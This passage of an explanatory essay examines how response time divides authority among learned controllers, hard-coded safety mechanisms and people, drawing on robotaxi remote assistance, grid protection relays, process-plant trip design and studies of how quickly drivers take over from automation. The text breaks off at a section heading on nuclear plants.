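# Response time and the division of authority between learned and hard-coded control

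## Response time, authority and the two kinds of controller

Engineers who build a machine that acts on the world must decide whether a model that has learned from data, a fixed rule or a person controls it at each moment. One way to choose is by how soon a decision has to take effect. Power engineers, chemical engineers, roboticists, car makers and stock exchanges all use some version of this idea, but it has no accepted name and no founding text states it for all of them. The general principle is a synthesis of their separate practices.

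In a robotaxi, a taxi that drives with nobody at the wheel, several systems and people share the decisions. In the cars of the American company Zoox, a main AI system plans the path. A separate collision checker runs its own perception and can veto that path, while remote staff give help but never drive (The Next Web, 2026). Their response times differ greatly. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation of seven self-driving companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Zoox put the worst-case delay on its link to remote staff at 333 milliseconds, not counting the time a person needs to think. Remote staff would therefore be too slow to brake for a child who has stepped off the kerb, though they may be very good judges of whether a half-closed road is open to traffic. How far is the time available for a decision a sound guide to who, or what, should make it?

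### Learned and hard-coded control

A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience, such as a neural network that plans a car's path or a language-model agent that sends payments. A hard-coded controller uses rules, circuits or programs that people designed and that do not change with experience.

The electricity grid has some of the plainest examples of hard-coded control. PJM (2025), which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, teaches that a protective relay monitors a quantity, such as current, and operates when that quantity passes a preset limit. The relay may then open a circuit breaker. Such a mechanism is an interlock, which forbids or forces an action when a measured condition holds. If the interlock automatically takes the system to its safe state, the event is called a trip.

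A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm, such as a closed valve or a stopped arm. Designers choose it beforehand. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Fail Safe Shutdown* describes a control system whose outputs go to a predefined state within a specified delay after a power drop or an internal failure. Some machines have no such convenient state. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* gives stopping the motor as the typical safe state, except in a flying aeroplane. A robotaxi can stop safely in a quiet side street, but it becomes an obstacle if it stops in the middle of a junction.

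Real machines mix the two kinds of control, often inside one component. Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) describes the perception in its cars' collision checker as a combination of geometric algorithms and deep learning, although the checker looks like the hard-coded part of the car. Waymo, a rival company, has a validation layer that checks every path its driving system proposes against fixed physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer "AI-based". "Learned" and "hard-coded" therefore describe parts of a machine better than whole machines, and sometimes only a step within a part.

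### Time available and response time

The time available lasts from the onset of a fault or hazard until it is too late to prevent the harm. The process industry, which runs refineries and chemical plants, calls this the process safety time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, uses the definition in the international standard IEC 61508-2, which is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act.

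Response time is what a controller or person needs to detect the problem, decide, act and have the action take effect. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communication, reproduces a strict version for automatic safety functions. The clock starts when a sensor responds and stops when the actuator has reached its safe state, and the figure is the worst case, with errors or failures present. A controller is fast enough if

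detection + decision + action + effect < time available

with worst-case values on the left. Plant engineers have to prove this inequality for each automatic safety function, by a calculation that Gould (2025) calls process safety time analysis.

The decision can be the smallest part of the total response time. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* gives the timings for a fault on a 345-kilovolt line in New Mexico. At one end of the line, the relay operated in 1.56 milliseconds and the fault cleared in 24.36, so the relay accounted for about 6% of the total. Nearly all the rest was the time the circuit breaker took to open. A relay twice as fast would have saved less than a millisecond. SEL, the relay's manufacturer, therefore includes the relay, communication delay and breaker when it states a protection system's speed.

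Faster decisions also lead to more false trips, which are trips when no hazard is present. A relay needs time to reach a decision with enough certainty, and the encyclopedia article *Electric Power, System Protection, Control, and Monitoring of* describes the inverse relation between speed and certainty as among the most basic properties of protection systems. Car makers face the same tradeoff. In November 2026 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed to delay its performance rule for automatic emergency brakes until September 2031, and in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* it asked for data on brakes that act without cause.

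When a person makes the decision, the response time also includes the wait in the queue. Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or 43 cars each. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Those figures are for the connection on a normal day. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they sent remote staff a request for confirmation and waited. From about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded the usual volume and answers came late. Shortly before 6 p.m., the company suspended its service.

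In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Still, the cars that waited at dark junctions added to the jam. The network was presumably as fast as before, but the wait for a free person had grown.

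### Advice, action, veto and override

Authority is the power to determine what the actuator, account or system does, including by overriding another controller. People tend to conflate four roles when they discuss who is "in control".

A controller can give advice, which leaves authority where it was, or it can move the actuator itself. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* makes this distinction for American cars. A forward collision warning alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, while automatic emergency braking applies them if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver has braked too gently.

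A veto blocks an action without choosing a replacement, as Zoox's collision checker can do with a planned path. A moving car always needs a path, so a veto is useful only with a default behind it, such as braking. An override replaces one controller's command with another's, and it can run in both directions. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) requires an emergency braking phase after the warning, subject to provisions on interruption by the driver. The system can therefore brake when the driver fails to act, and the driver can take back authority.

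A controller's role on paper may differ from its role in practice. Waymo's remote staff give advice that the car can reject. Yet the Markey report says federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. In that case, the advice determined what the car did. During the San Francisco blackout, a car that would not move without confirmation also gave the remote worker something close to a veto, because it stayed stopped if the worker did not respond. What the machine does when advice is wrong or fails to arrive shows who holds authority.

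### The principle in its simple form

The simplest version of the principle assigns decisions by deadline. Fixed mechanisms make those due within milliseconds, learned systems make slower ones, and people make the slowest.

Part of this is familiar from robotics. *Hierarchical Control*, a textbook section on artint.info, rejects the design in which one large reasoning program reads all the sensors and issues all the commands, because it is too slow for tasks such as avoiding obstacles. The alternative is a stack of layers, in which the lower ones run faster and plan less far ahead. Waymo similarly uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to supply hints to a faster system. These models help with rare scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but the company judges them too slow for real-time control.

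Neither example quite fits the simple principle, however. Both designs sort decisions by speed, but this doesn't separate learned control from hard-coded control. The upper layers of the textbook's delivery robot are programs that people wrote, and the fast and slow systems in Waymo's car are both learned.

Actual deadlines span several orders of magnitude. *Protection* (Rodrick, 2015), a paper for the panel that reviews Britain's Grid Code, sets out how quickly equipment must clear a fault. GTC's *G99 Protection Settings* (2020) lists trip times for British generators, which depend on how far the grid's frequency has fallen below its normal 50 hertz. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) summarises a proposal to warn drivers at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or when braking starts if the system cannot anticipate the collision that early. It also records that the car industry supports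 dropping the 0.8-second requirement altogether. In a process plant, an alarm gives the operator a chance to act before the automatic trip. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) shows this sequence as a timeline.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation of a high-speed protection relay | Fixed mechanism | Under 50 ms | *Electric Power, System Protection, Control, and Monitoring of* |
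| Clearing a fault on Britain's 400 kV grid | Fixed mechanism | 80 ms, the strictest limit that a connection agreement may set | Rodrick |
| Back-up clearance if the main protection fails | Fixed mechanism | 300 or 800 ms, depending on the connection | Rodrick |
| Reaction to a collision warning before the brakes act | Driver | 0.8 s (proposed) | GlobalAutoRegs |
| Disconnecting a generator when frequency falls | Fixed mechanism | 0.5 s at 47 Hz, 20 s at 47.5 Hz | GTC |
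| Helping a robotaxi that cannot proceed | Remote staff | 120 s, the point at which California counts a stoppage | Waymo |
| Response to a plant alarm | Operator | No common figure; the interval between alarm and trip in that plant | PTQ |

The table fits the simple principle only loosely. Fixed mechanisms fill the top rows, as expected, but one of them waits 20 seconds, long after a driver would have had to react. What counts as fast or slow also depends on the environment, as the roboticist Erann Gat observed of layered robots.

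Deadlines also divide authority among fixed mechanisms. Rodrick describes a generator whose two main protections have failed. Its back-up operates within 800 milliseconds, but the back-up on the grid's side typically operates within 500, so the grid's device acts first. That device disconnects far more equipment, possibly a whole substation, and the lost generation could exceed 1,800 megawatts. Both devices are hard-coded and work as designed. The damage comes from the order in which they act, so Rodrick proposes resetting the delays.

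### A weak claim and a strong claim

The simple principle combines two claims that should be considered separately. The weak claim is that no decision-maker may have authority over a decision it cannot make in time. The strong claim is that short deadlines call for hard-coded control.

The weak claim is close to the inequality given above, with "authority" added. EEMUA's note to its definition states for process plants that the safety system should be able to respond quickly enough to avert the hazardous event, even in the worst case. The claim only rules out controllers that are too slow. It rules out relying on the remote worker to brake for the child, but leaves open whether a fixed rule or a neural network should do it. It also doesn't reserve slow decisions for people, since a relay can wait 20 seconds too.

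A person who could never react within 80 milliseconds can still choose, years earlier, the current at which a relay will operate. Hard-coded control is in this sense a human decision made in advance. Engineers can also give a person more time to decide by slowing the machine. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo permits some of its staff to prompt a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a lane. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that the company has never used this power outside training. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car covers about 5.4 metres at 40 miles per hour and 1.3 metres at 10.

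A short response time is not enough to establish the strong claim. One argument for the claim is that capable learned models are large and large models are slow. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that although the company's biggest models cannot run on the car for real-time decisions, it trains smaller models to reproduce what they do, and these run on board in real time. A better argument is that nobody can catch a mistake before it does harm if the decision takes effect within a few milliseconds, which is a reason to prefer a mechanism whose every response people could examine beforehand. The short deadline makes this verification more important, but a learned controller could meet the requirement if people could verify it equally well, and a hard-coded program too tangled to check would fail it.

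An accident in which an operator had 10 seconds and needed 30 therefore supports the weak claim but is not evidence for or against the strong one. A case supports the strong claim only if a learned controller was fast enough and a fixed mechanism was still the better choice. Such cases are harder to find, but they are the real test of whether response time is the right basis for dividing authority.

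## How process plants divide a deadline between controller, operator and automatic trip

Process plants rarely give one controller all the available time. They use a series of safeguards, called protection layers, each with its own threshold, so that a later one acts only if the earlier ones have failed. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a set of slides from the automation supplier Honeywell, illustrates these layers with a pressure vessel. The process control system, which runs the plant from minute to minute, holds the vessel at 3 bar. If the pressure rises to 3.5 bar, an alarm alerts the operator. At 3.75 bar an automatic trip closes a shut-off valve, and at 4 bar a relief valve opens mechanically. The vessel's rated limit is 5 bar. If it still ruptures, the remaining layers, such as water deluge and plant and community emergency plans, can only limit the damage.

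The controller and the trip both act within seconds, but the operator, who comes between them, needs minutes. Engineers provide that time by setting the alarm to sound before the measurement reaches the trip point. According to Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, one reason to do this is that a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. The trip closes its valve whenever the measurement crosses the trip point, even if the reading is wrong.

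### Why the layers must fail separately

To estimate how often an accident will happen, engineers use layer of protection analysis. In its simplest form this is one multiplication:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating fault × probability that layer 1 fails × probability that layer 2 fails × …

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, gives a fuller version of the calculation. This version also multiplies by the chance that other necessary conditions hold, such as a tank being filled, and adds up the results for every fault that could start the accident.

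Multiplying the initiating fault's frequency by the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of that fault. Bridges requires that no single failure disable two layers. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, applies the same idea to equipment by requiring that the automatic safety system share no sensor, logic or valve with the process control system. In Goteti's vessel, the controller fails once in 10 years, and the trip and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100 when needed, which gives one accident in 100,000 years. This calculation omits the alarm at 3.5 bar, which Bridges's rule would exclude because the alarm runs in the controller whose failure starts the accident.

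The rule also applies to people. If an operator's mistake starts the sequence, Bridges gives that operator no credit for correcting it, because the fatigue, distraction or overload that caused the mistake is probably still present. The fuel-storage report makes a similar distinction. If a tank gauge fails, the operator filling the tank may still count as a safeguard, provided a separate high-level alarm sounds. A later response by the same operator may not count if the operator simply failed to stop the filling.

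Separate equipment can still fail in the same incident. Akintoye and Harrow's *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (2016) describes such a case at the Buncefield oil depot in England. A faulty level sensor kept the high-level alarm from reaching the operator, the independent switch that should have stopped the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper from the safety consultancy exida, puts the loss at £1 billion. Engineers therefore look for hidden links between layers. These include shared power supplies, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff, according to a guide to control systems by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

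### When the clock starts

IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the general standard IEC 61508, defines process safety time in nearly the same words as that standard, so the period starts when the fault occurs.

In practice engineers often start it later. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts from the trip point, because nobody may know when the initiating fault occurred. Akintoye and Harrow count from the alarm and make a first estimate by division:

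process safety time = (hazardous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow studied a distillation column in which the alarm sounds at 0.9 bar above atmospheric pressure and the design limit is 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose by a steady 0.5 bar a minute, a rate chosen here only for illustration, the operator and the automatic trip would share 8.8 minutes. Real pressures do not rise so evenly, so Akintoye and Harrow check the estimate against a dynamic simulation of the plant. Chevron's *Process Safety Time* (2026) also presents a static calculation alongside a dynamic model, and lists underestimated response delays and outdated assumptions among the things that can go wrong.

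Gould's case study shows how engineers can divide the process safety time once they know it. At a British refinery, water sprays cool steam before it enters older pipework with a design limit of 280°C. The sprays have a high-pressure and a medium-pressure supply. If only the high-pressure supply fails, the control system can compensate by opening the medium-pressure supply further, making a trip unnecessary. In the simulation of that fault, the steam passes 280°C after 44 seconds, which starts a timer. The control system then has 5 minutes to bring the temperature down. If it doesn't, the trip has 1 minute 12 seconds to act before the pipe wall reaches the limit. These three periods make up the process safety time of 6 minutes 56 seconds.

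Losing both supplies is more urgent because the steam reaches 400°C in 3 minutes 47 seconds. At that temperature, a second set point trips the system immediately, with 1 minute 19 seconds to spare. The control system therefore keeps authority for longer when the fault is mild. Gould allows it to avert a trip but assumes throughout the safety calculation that it does nothing useful.

### Sensor, logic and valve

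The trip has to respond within the time that is left. Gould estimates that it takes 15 to 60 seconds. The temperature sensor, which sits in a protective metal sleeve, takes 5 to 40 seconds to register the change. The logic takes 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and the signal another half-second. The 18-inch valve takes 9 to 18 seconds to close. As with the power line in New Mexico, the logic accounts for little of the total, here about 3%. Someone who wanted a faster trip would start with the sensor sleeve or the valve.

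A common rule of thumb allows a trip to use at most half the process safety time. Dearden calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary" and works out what it assumes. Valves begin to stick and sensors foul, so a trip slows down with age, and one that starts at half the limit can double its response time before it becomes too slow. Doubling over 10 years in service means growth of about 7% a year, a rate that Dearden finds disconcertingly high. The proposed alternative is to set the margin by the ageing that engineers expect:

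response time when new × e^(annual growth × years in service) < process safety time

The full method applies this to the sensor, logic and valve separately and subtracts an allowance for error in the trip setting. For valves in clean service, Dearden suggests assuming that response time grows by 2% a year. A new trip could then use about 82% of the process safety time and still be fast enough after 10 years. For equipment that handles fouling or crystallising fluids, the default stays at 7% a year, which gives the half rule again.

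Dearden's version is better reasoned, though its growth rates are admittedly suggestions "for want of anything better". Under either version, the result also depends on when timing starts. In the steam example, Gould's upper estimate of 60 seconds is 14% of the full process safety time but 83% of the time left after the delay, so the same trip passes the half rule on the first measure and fails it on the second.

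### When an operator earns credit

For operators, the half rule comes with a minimum. Under Bridges's criteria, the maximum allowable response time, within which the operator must diagnose the problem, make the change and get out of harm's way, should be at most half the process safety time. It should also exceed 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and 10 minutes if the work is out in the plant. The process safety time must therefore exceed 10 minutes for a control-room response and 20 minutes for field work. The criteria assign a failure probability of 1 in 10 to an operator who meets them and treat any other operator as certain to fail.

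Much of this time is for deciding what to do. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) restates the criteria and allows a fixed 5 minutes for the decision in a simple unit and 10 in a complex one. The longer figure comes from older research on nuclear control rooms. An operator's response to a fault they have never met earns no credit, however much time there is. To earn credit, the operator needs a clear alarm, a written troubleshooting guide and enough practice for the response to become second nature. Plant engineers count on operators only for responses that come close to following a fixed rule, even though people may be most useful when something unfamiliar happens.

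Other guidance sets longer minimums. Akintoye and Harrow cite the 2007 edition of EEMUA's alarm guide, which recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm to count as a safety layer. They simulated three faults in a xylene plant, and all three left far less time than that, so none of the alarms could count. exida applies its normal 90% success rate only when more than 20 minutes are available, but also mentions a company that refuses to count an alarm only when the process safety time is below 10 minutes. An alarm with 15 minutes could therefore count fully at one plant and not at all at another.

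Drills at three chemical companies provide some direct evidence of how fast operators respond. Supervisors handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed their responses. Across 98 tests of 12 alarms, the average times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed. The drills support the claim that trained people can carry out a known response in time. They are weaker evidence for the 1-in-10 figure for any particular alarm, because some alarms had only five tests, and an operator who fails 1 time in 10 would pass five in a row 59% of the time. The tests also left out detection, as Bridges and colleagues acknowledge, because operators were handed the alarm on a card.

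In a real upset, detecting the problem can be the hard part. Before the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. The American alarm standard that exida cites sets the most an operator can manage at an average of two alarms in 10 minutes. Like Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout, these operators faced a queue, and a drill with one card does not reproduce that.

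### What a short deadline costs

Suppose that a fault occurs 0.1 times a year, the operator fails to correct it 1 time in 10, and the automatic trip fails 1 time in 100. If the layers are independent,

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

or one in 10,000 years. Now suppose that the process safety time is 8 minutes. Half of that is 4 minutes, which is below Bridges's minimum even for a control-room response. The operator earns no credit, and the calculation becomes

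0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year

or one in 1,000 years. Nothing about the plant's equipment has changed, but the estimate is ten times worse.

If the company's target is one accident in 10,000 years, it must reduce the risk by a further factor of ten. It could install a trip that fails only 1 time in 1,000, which is one step up the standards' scale of safety integrity levels, or add another layer of protection. Bridges and colleagues also suggest redesigning the operator's task to take less time, or redesigning the process to remove the risk. A short deadline therefore takes authority from the operator and raises the standard that the automatic protection must meet.

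A shared part can have the same effect. If the alarm and the trip in this example used one sensor, and that sensor failed 1 time in 100, each failure would disable both layers. The accident frequency would then be at least 0.001 a year, however good the operator was.

The jump from full credit to none is a convention. A control-room operator with 11 minutes instead of 8 would get full credit, although the extra 3 minutes would not make anyone ten times more reliable. Bridges and colleagues use a finer method for estimating human error, multiplying the error rate by 10 when time is barely adequate and reducing it when there is plenty. The threshold is cruder, but an inspector can check it, and it stops a design team from claiming a small benefit from an operator who would have to rush.

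### Is an alarm with an operator a safety function?

Engineers disagree about whether an alarm and the person who answers it can form a safety function as IEC 61511 defines it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* accepts that they can. It treats an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to 10 as a low-integrity function with lighter requirements. Above that, it treats the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and valve as a safety instrumented system, the standard's term for the equipment behind automatic trips.

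By contrast, Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis, argues that a safety instrumented system must be a complete automatic loop that senses a condition and acts on it without a person, and that alarms belong under a separate standard. Marszal has worked on the American committee for the safety standard since 1994 and describes long arguments there. He believes nearly all practitioners agree with him, but concedes that the text can support the other reading because a note to the definition of an instrumented system includes alarm functions.

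The dispute is over which rules govern the equipment, not whether an operator can prevent an accident. On Marszal's reading, nobody ever needs to buy an alarm panel with a safety rating, while under HSE's guidance a plant that relies heavily on an operator must show that the whole chain is good enough. HSE's approach seems safer where a company claims a risk reduction of more than a factor of 10, since such claims are hard to support. HSE's guide to control systems allows an operator failure rate of 1 in 100 at best, and only with exceptional care in training and alarm design. exida says plants rarely achieve this. Goteti lists a failure probability between 0.5 and 1 for a trained person under stress.

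### False trips and voting sensors

A plant that left out its unreliable operators and tripped at the first sign of trouble would lose production to needless trips. Gould reports that the steam system could take several shifts to recover from one, because hot pipes and valves must cool and warm slowly, and that losing steam could set off shutdowns elsewhere in the refinery. exida puts the lost production from a refinery trip at more than $1 million an hour.

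Gould's 5-minute timer avoids some false trips by waiting. Where there is no time to wait, engineers can install several sensors and set how many must signal a hazard before the plant trips. In a one-of-two arrangement, either sensor can trip the plant. A two-of-two arrangement requires both, and a two-of-three arrangement requires any two. Suppose, for example, that each sensor misses a real hazard 1 time in 100 and signals a false one 1 time in 100, independently of the others.

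| Arrangement | Misses a real hazard | Trips falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One of two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Two of two | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two of three | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |

One-of-two voting is the safest arrangement but causes the most false trips, while two-of-two is the least safe and causes the fewest. Two-of-three is better than a single sensor on both counts but needs two more instruments. Goteti ranks the four arrangements in the same order. IEC 61511 requires tolerance only of dangerous failures, as Marszal points out, so the owner decides how much to spend on avoiding false trips.

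The table overstates the reliability of arrangements with more sensors, because sensors of the same make in the same fluid can foul together. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, three identical sensors will all miss the hazard about 1 time in 1,000, and adding a fourth will not help much. HSE recommends using diverse technologies to guard against such failures.

Voting also helps only if the sensors are the weak point. Goteti estimates a trip's average probability of failure as half the yearly rate of hidden dangerous faults multiplied by the years between tests. With annual tests, an ordinary valve contributes 0.05, the sensor 0.005 and the logic 0.0005. The valve accounts for 90% of the total, and the trip as a whole fails about 1 time in 18. Adding a second valve, so that either can stop the flow, reduces this to 1 in 125. Testing the original equipment monthly would reduce it even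 more.

### Where a learned controller could fit

The logic is the part of a trip that a learned model might replace. It accounts for about 3% of the response time in Gould's example and 1% of the failure probability in Goteti's, so neither speed nor hardware reliability explains why plants keep it hard-coded.

A better explanation is the errors these calculations leave out. Goteti's formula covers random hardware faults, such as a part wearing out. A software bug or a wrong specification is a systematic fault, which is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Goteti notes that engineers have no mathematical model for such faults, and Marszal calls it "a fool's errand" to apply the probability formula to them. Plants deal with them through specification, review and testing. A learned model's mistakes are mostly systematic, and they are harder to find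 by review because nobody wrote the rule that produces them. They are also harder to find by testing. A technician can check a pressure trip by raising the signal past 3.75 bar, but a model that weighs 50 measurements has no single threshold to check.

The standards do not make it easy to use a learned trip. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003) and since replaced, covers plant software written in languages that limit what a programmer can do. Software in general-purpose languages is left to IEC 61508, which would presumably also apply to a neural network. In its guide to control systems, HSE describes the use of a "learning system" for direct process control as novel and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks, but does not ban it. This advice is old, since the guide lists parts of IEC 61508 as drafts. In the same guide,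 HSE prefers simple technology to complex for protection against the gravest hazards.

Recent guidance on response time also does not settle whether a learned model could serve as the trip. Chevron's method passes or fails a protection layer by comparing its response time with the process safety time, and a learned layer could pass that test as well as a hard-coded one. Bridges and colleagues recommend an instrumented layer when an operator is too slow, but they do so because it is faster. The fuel-storage report also requires every protection layer to be auditable, and that requirement, rather than response time, would keep a learned model out of the trip.

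The process control layer is a more natural place for a learned controller, because the safety case already assumes that this layer will fail. Under the fuel-storage report's rules, a company may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), even if its record is better, unless the company builds and manages the system to the safety standard. A learned controller could therefore run the process more efficiently than a conventional one without anyone having to prove that it is safer. The independent trip and relief valve would still be in place if it failed.

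That arrangement protects the plant only if the learned controller fails no more often than the analysis assumes. If the controller upset the process once a year instead of once every 10 years, the accident frequency in the worked example would rise tenfold, as much as it did when the analysis stopped counting on the operator to respond. HSE therefore requires that control system failures not place demands on the protection layers more often than their designers anticipated.

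A learned model could also advise the operator, for example by ranking alarms when many sound at once. HSE describes operator support as the normal use of expert systems, an older form of AI built from rules. Such advice leaves formal authority with the operator, but the fuel-storage report warns about operators who come to rely on an aid to tell them when to act. It treats these aids as part of the control system and does not count them as a separate layer of protection. If one learned model both ran the process and ranked the alarms, a single error could start an accident and push the warning down the operator's list.

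## How quickly people can take over from automation

Engineers who rely on a person as a safeguard need to know that person's response time, just as they need to know a valve's. A valve has done its job once it closes, but a driver who has grabbed the steering wheel still has to understand the situation, choose a response and bring the car back under steady control. Noticing, understanding, acting and regaining good control can each take a different length of time. Most measurements of these times come from studies of drivers.

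### From the first glance to the first action

Much of this research concerns conditional automation, in which the car drives itself and the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car issues a request. In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) argue that drivers move and think partly in parallel. Drivers typically look at the road within about a second of the request and touch the wheel within 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, but they may still be working out what is wrong at that point.

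This argument is based on an analysis of 89 drivers in a moving simulator. The automated car followed an SUV while the drivers worked on a visual task. After about 26 minutes of automated driving, the SUV swerved around a broken-down vehicle. Other traffic blocked the next lane, and the drivers had 4.9 to 6.6 seconds to avoid a crash. Drivers whose earlier eye movements showed poor monitoring of the road reacted later and were more likely to react wrongly, although they were physically ready to intervene as soon as everyone else.

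Zeeb and colleagues published a second experiment in 2016 that also measured how well people drove after taking over. Most of its 79 drivers were writing an email, reading the news or watching a video at 120 km/h when the lane markings faded in a bend. The drivers had 4 seconds before the system switched off, and a gust of wind then pushed the car sideways. Distraction did not significantly affect how soon their hands reached the wheel. But over the next 10 seconds, the drivers who had been reading or watching strayed an average of 0.28 to 0.29 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.20 metres for drivers with no other task.

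Eight or nine centimetres is not much on an empty motorway. The undistracted group also had only 11 drivers, so the study could have missed a modest delay in reaching the wheel. More worryingly, the drivers judged their own distraction poorly. They rated the video as the least distracting of the three tasks, yet among drivers who intervened before the system switched off, the video watchers took 3.02 seconds, compared with 1.86 for the undistracted drivers.

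### A response time that depends on the deadline

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the critical event, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds.

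In direct comparisons, giving drivers a longer time budget raised their average takeover time by 1.35 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they presumably saw no reason to hurry. Takeover time is therefore partly a choice, so engineers cannot measure it once and use the figure for every deadline.

A safety calculation needs the worst-case takeover time rather than the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing was urgent, after either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advise designers to consider that whole range. The upper figure probably overstates what a driver would need in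 an emergency, since these drivers had no reason to rush, but it is more than three times the 7 seconds that experiments commonly allow.

### How long driving stays unsteady

A driver who has just taken over needs time to deal with whatever prompted the request. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and propose that a car should calculate how early to issue the request:

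time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In ten studies that recommended a time budget, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, which left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated the buffer by subtracting takeover times from the recommended budgets, so it indicates how much slack researchers thought wise, not how long people drive badly after taking over. An article by the AI company TinyFish, which applies the driving research to people who approve software agents' actions, describes the buffer as the time a person needs before outcomes become acceptable, but the calculation does not show this. More slack is not always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

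Experiments that tracked the driving itself found longer times. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. In one drive the automation switched off after every 6 minutes, and in another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both, drivers took about 10 seconds to resume control and then made exaggerated steering corrections. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

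Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers' speed and weaving settled 8 to 10 seconds after taking over on simulated city roads, although heart rate and skin conductance took longer. They also summarise earlier work that found slower recovery. In three experiments, drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. In another, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane, and this continued for over five minutes.

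| Stage | Measure | Time after the request or handover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | First look at the road | 0.7–1 s | Zeeb and colleagues |
| Getting ready to act | Hands on the wheel | 1.2–1.8 s | Zeeb and colleagues |
| Acting | First intervention | 2.72 s on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Acting without urgency | Control resumed | 1.9–25.7 s | Eriksson and Stanton |
| Regaining control | Speed and weaving settle | 8–10 s | Gruden and colleagues |
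| Regaining control | Steering settles on a motorway | 35–40 s | Merat and colleagues |

The table has no row for understanding because none of these studies measured it directly. Researchers infer it from late or clumsy actions. The recovery times differ partly because each study used its own test of good driving, but even the shortest is about three times the average takeover time.

Most of these figures come from simulators. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. Their cars had systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and drivers often take over from such systems without being asked to. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided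 by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

The 78.5% does not prove that the drivers drove badly, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, and there is no comparable figure for people who had been driving manually all along. But the margin was often smallest just after the driver took over, and Wang and Zhou conclude that the car should keep assessing the risk of collision after the handover.

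### Why nuclear plants allow half an hour

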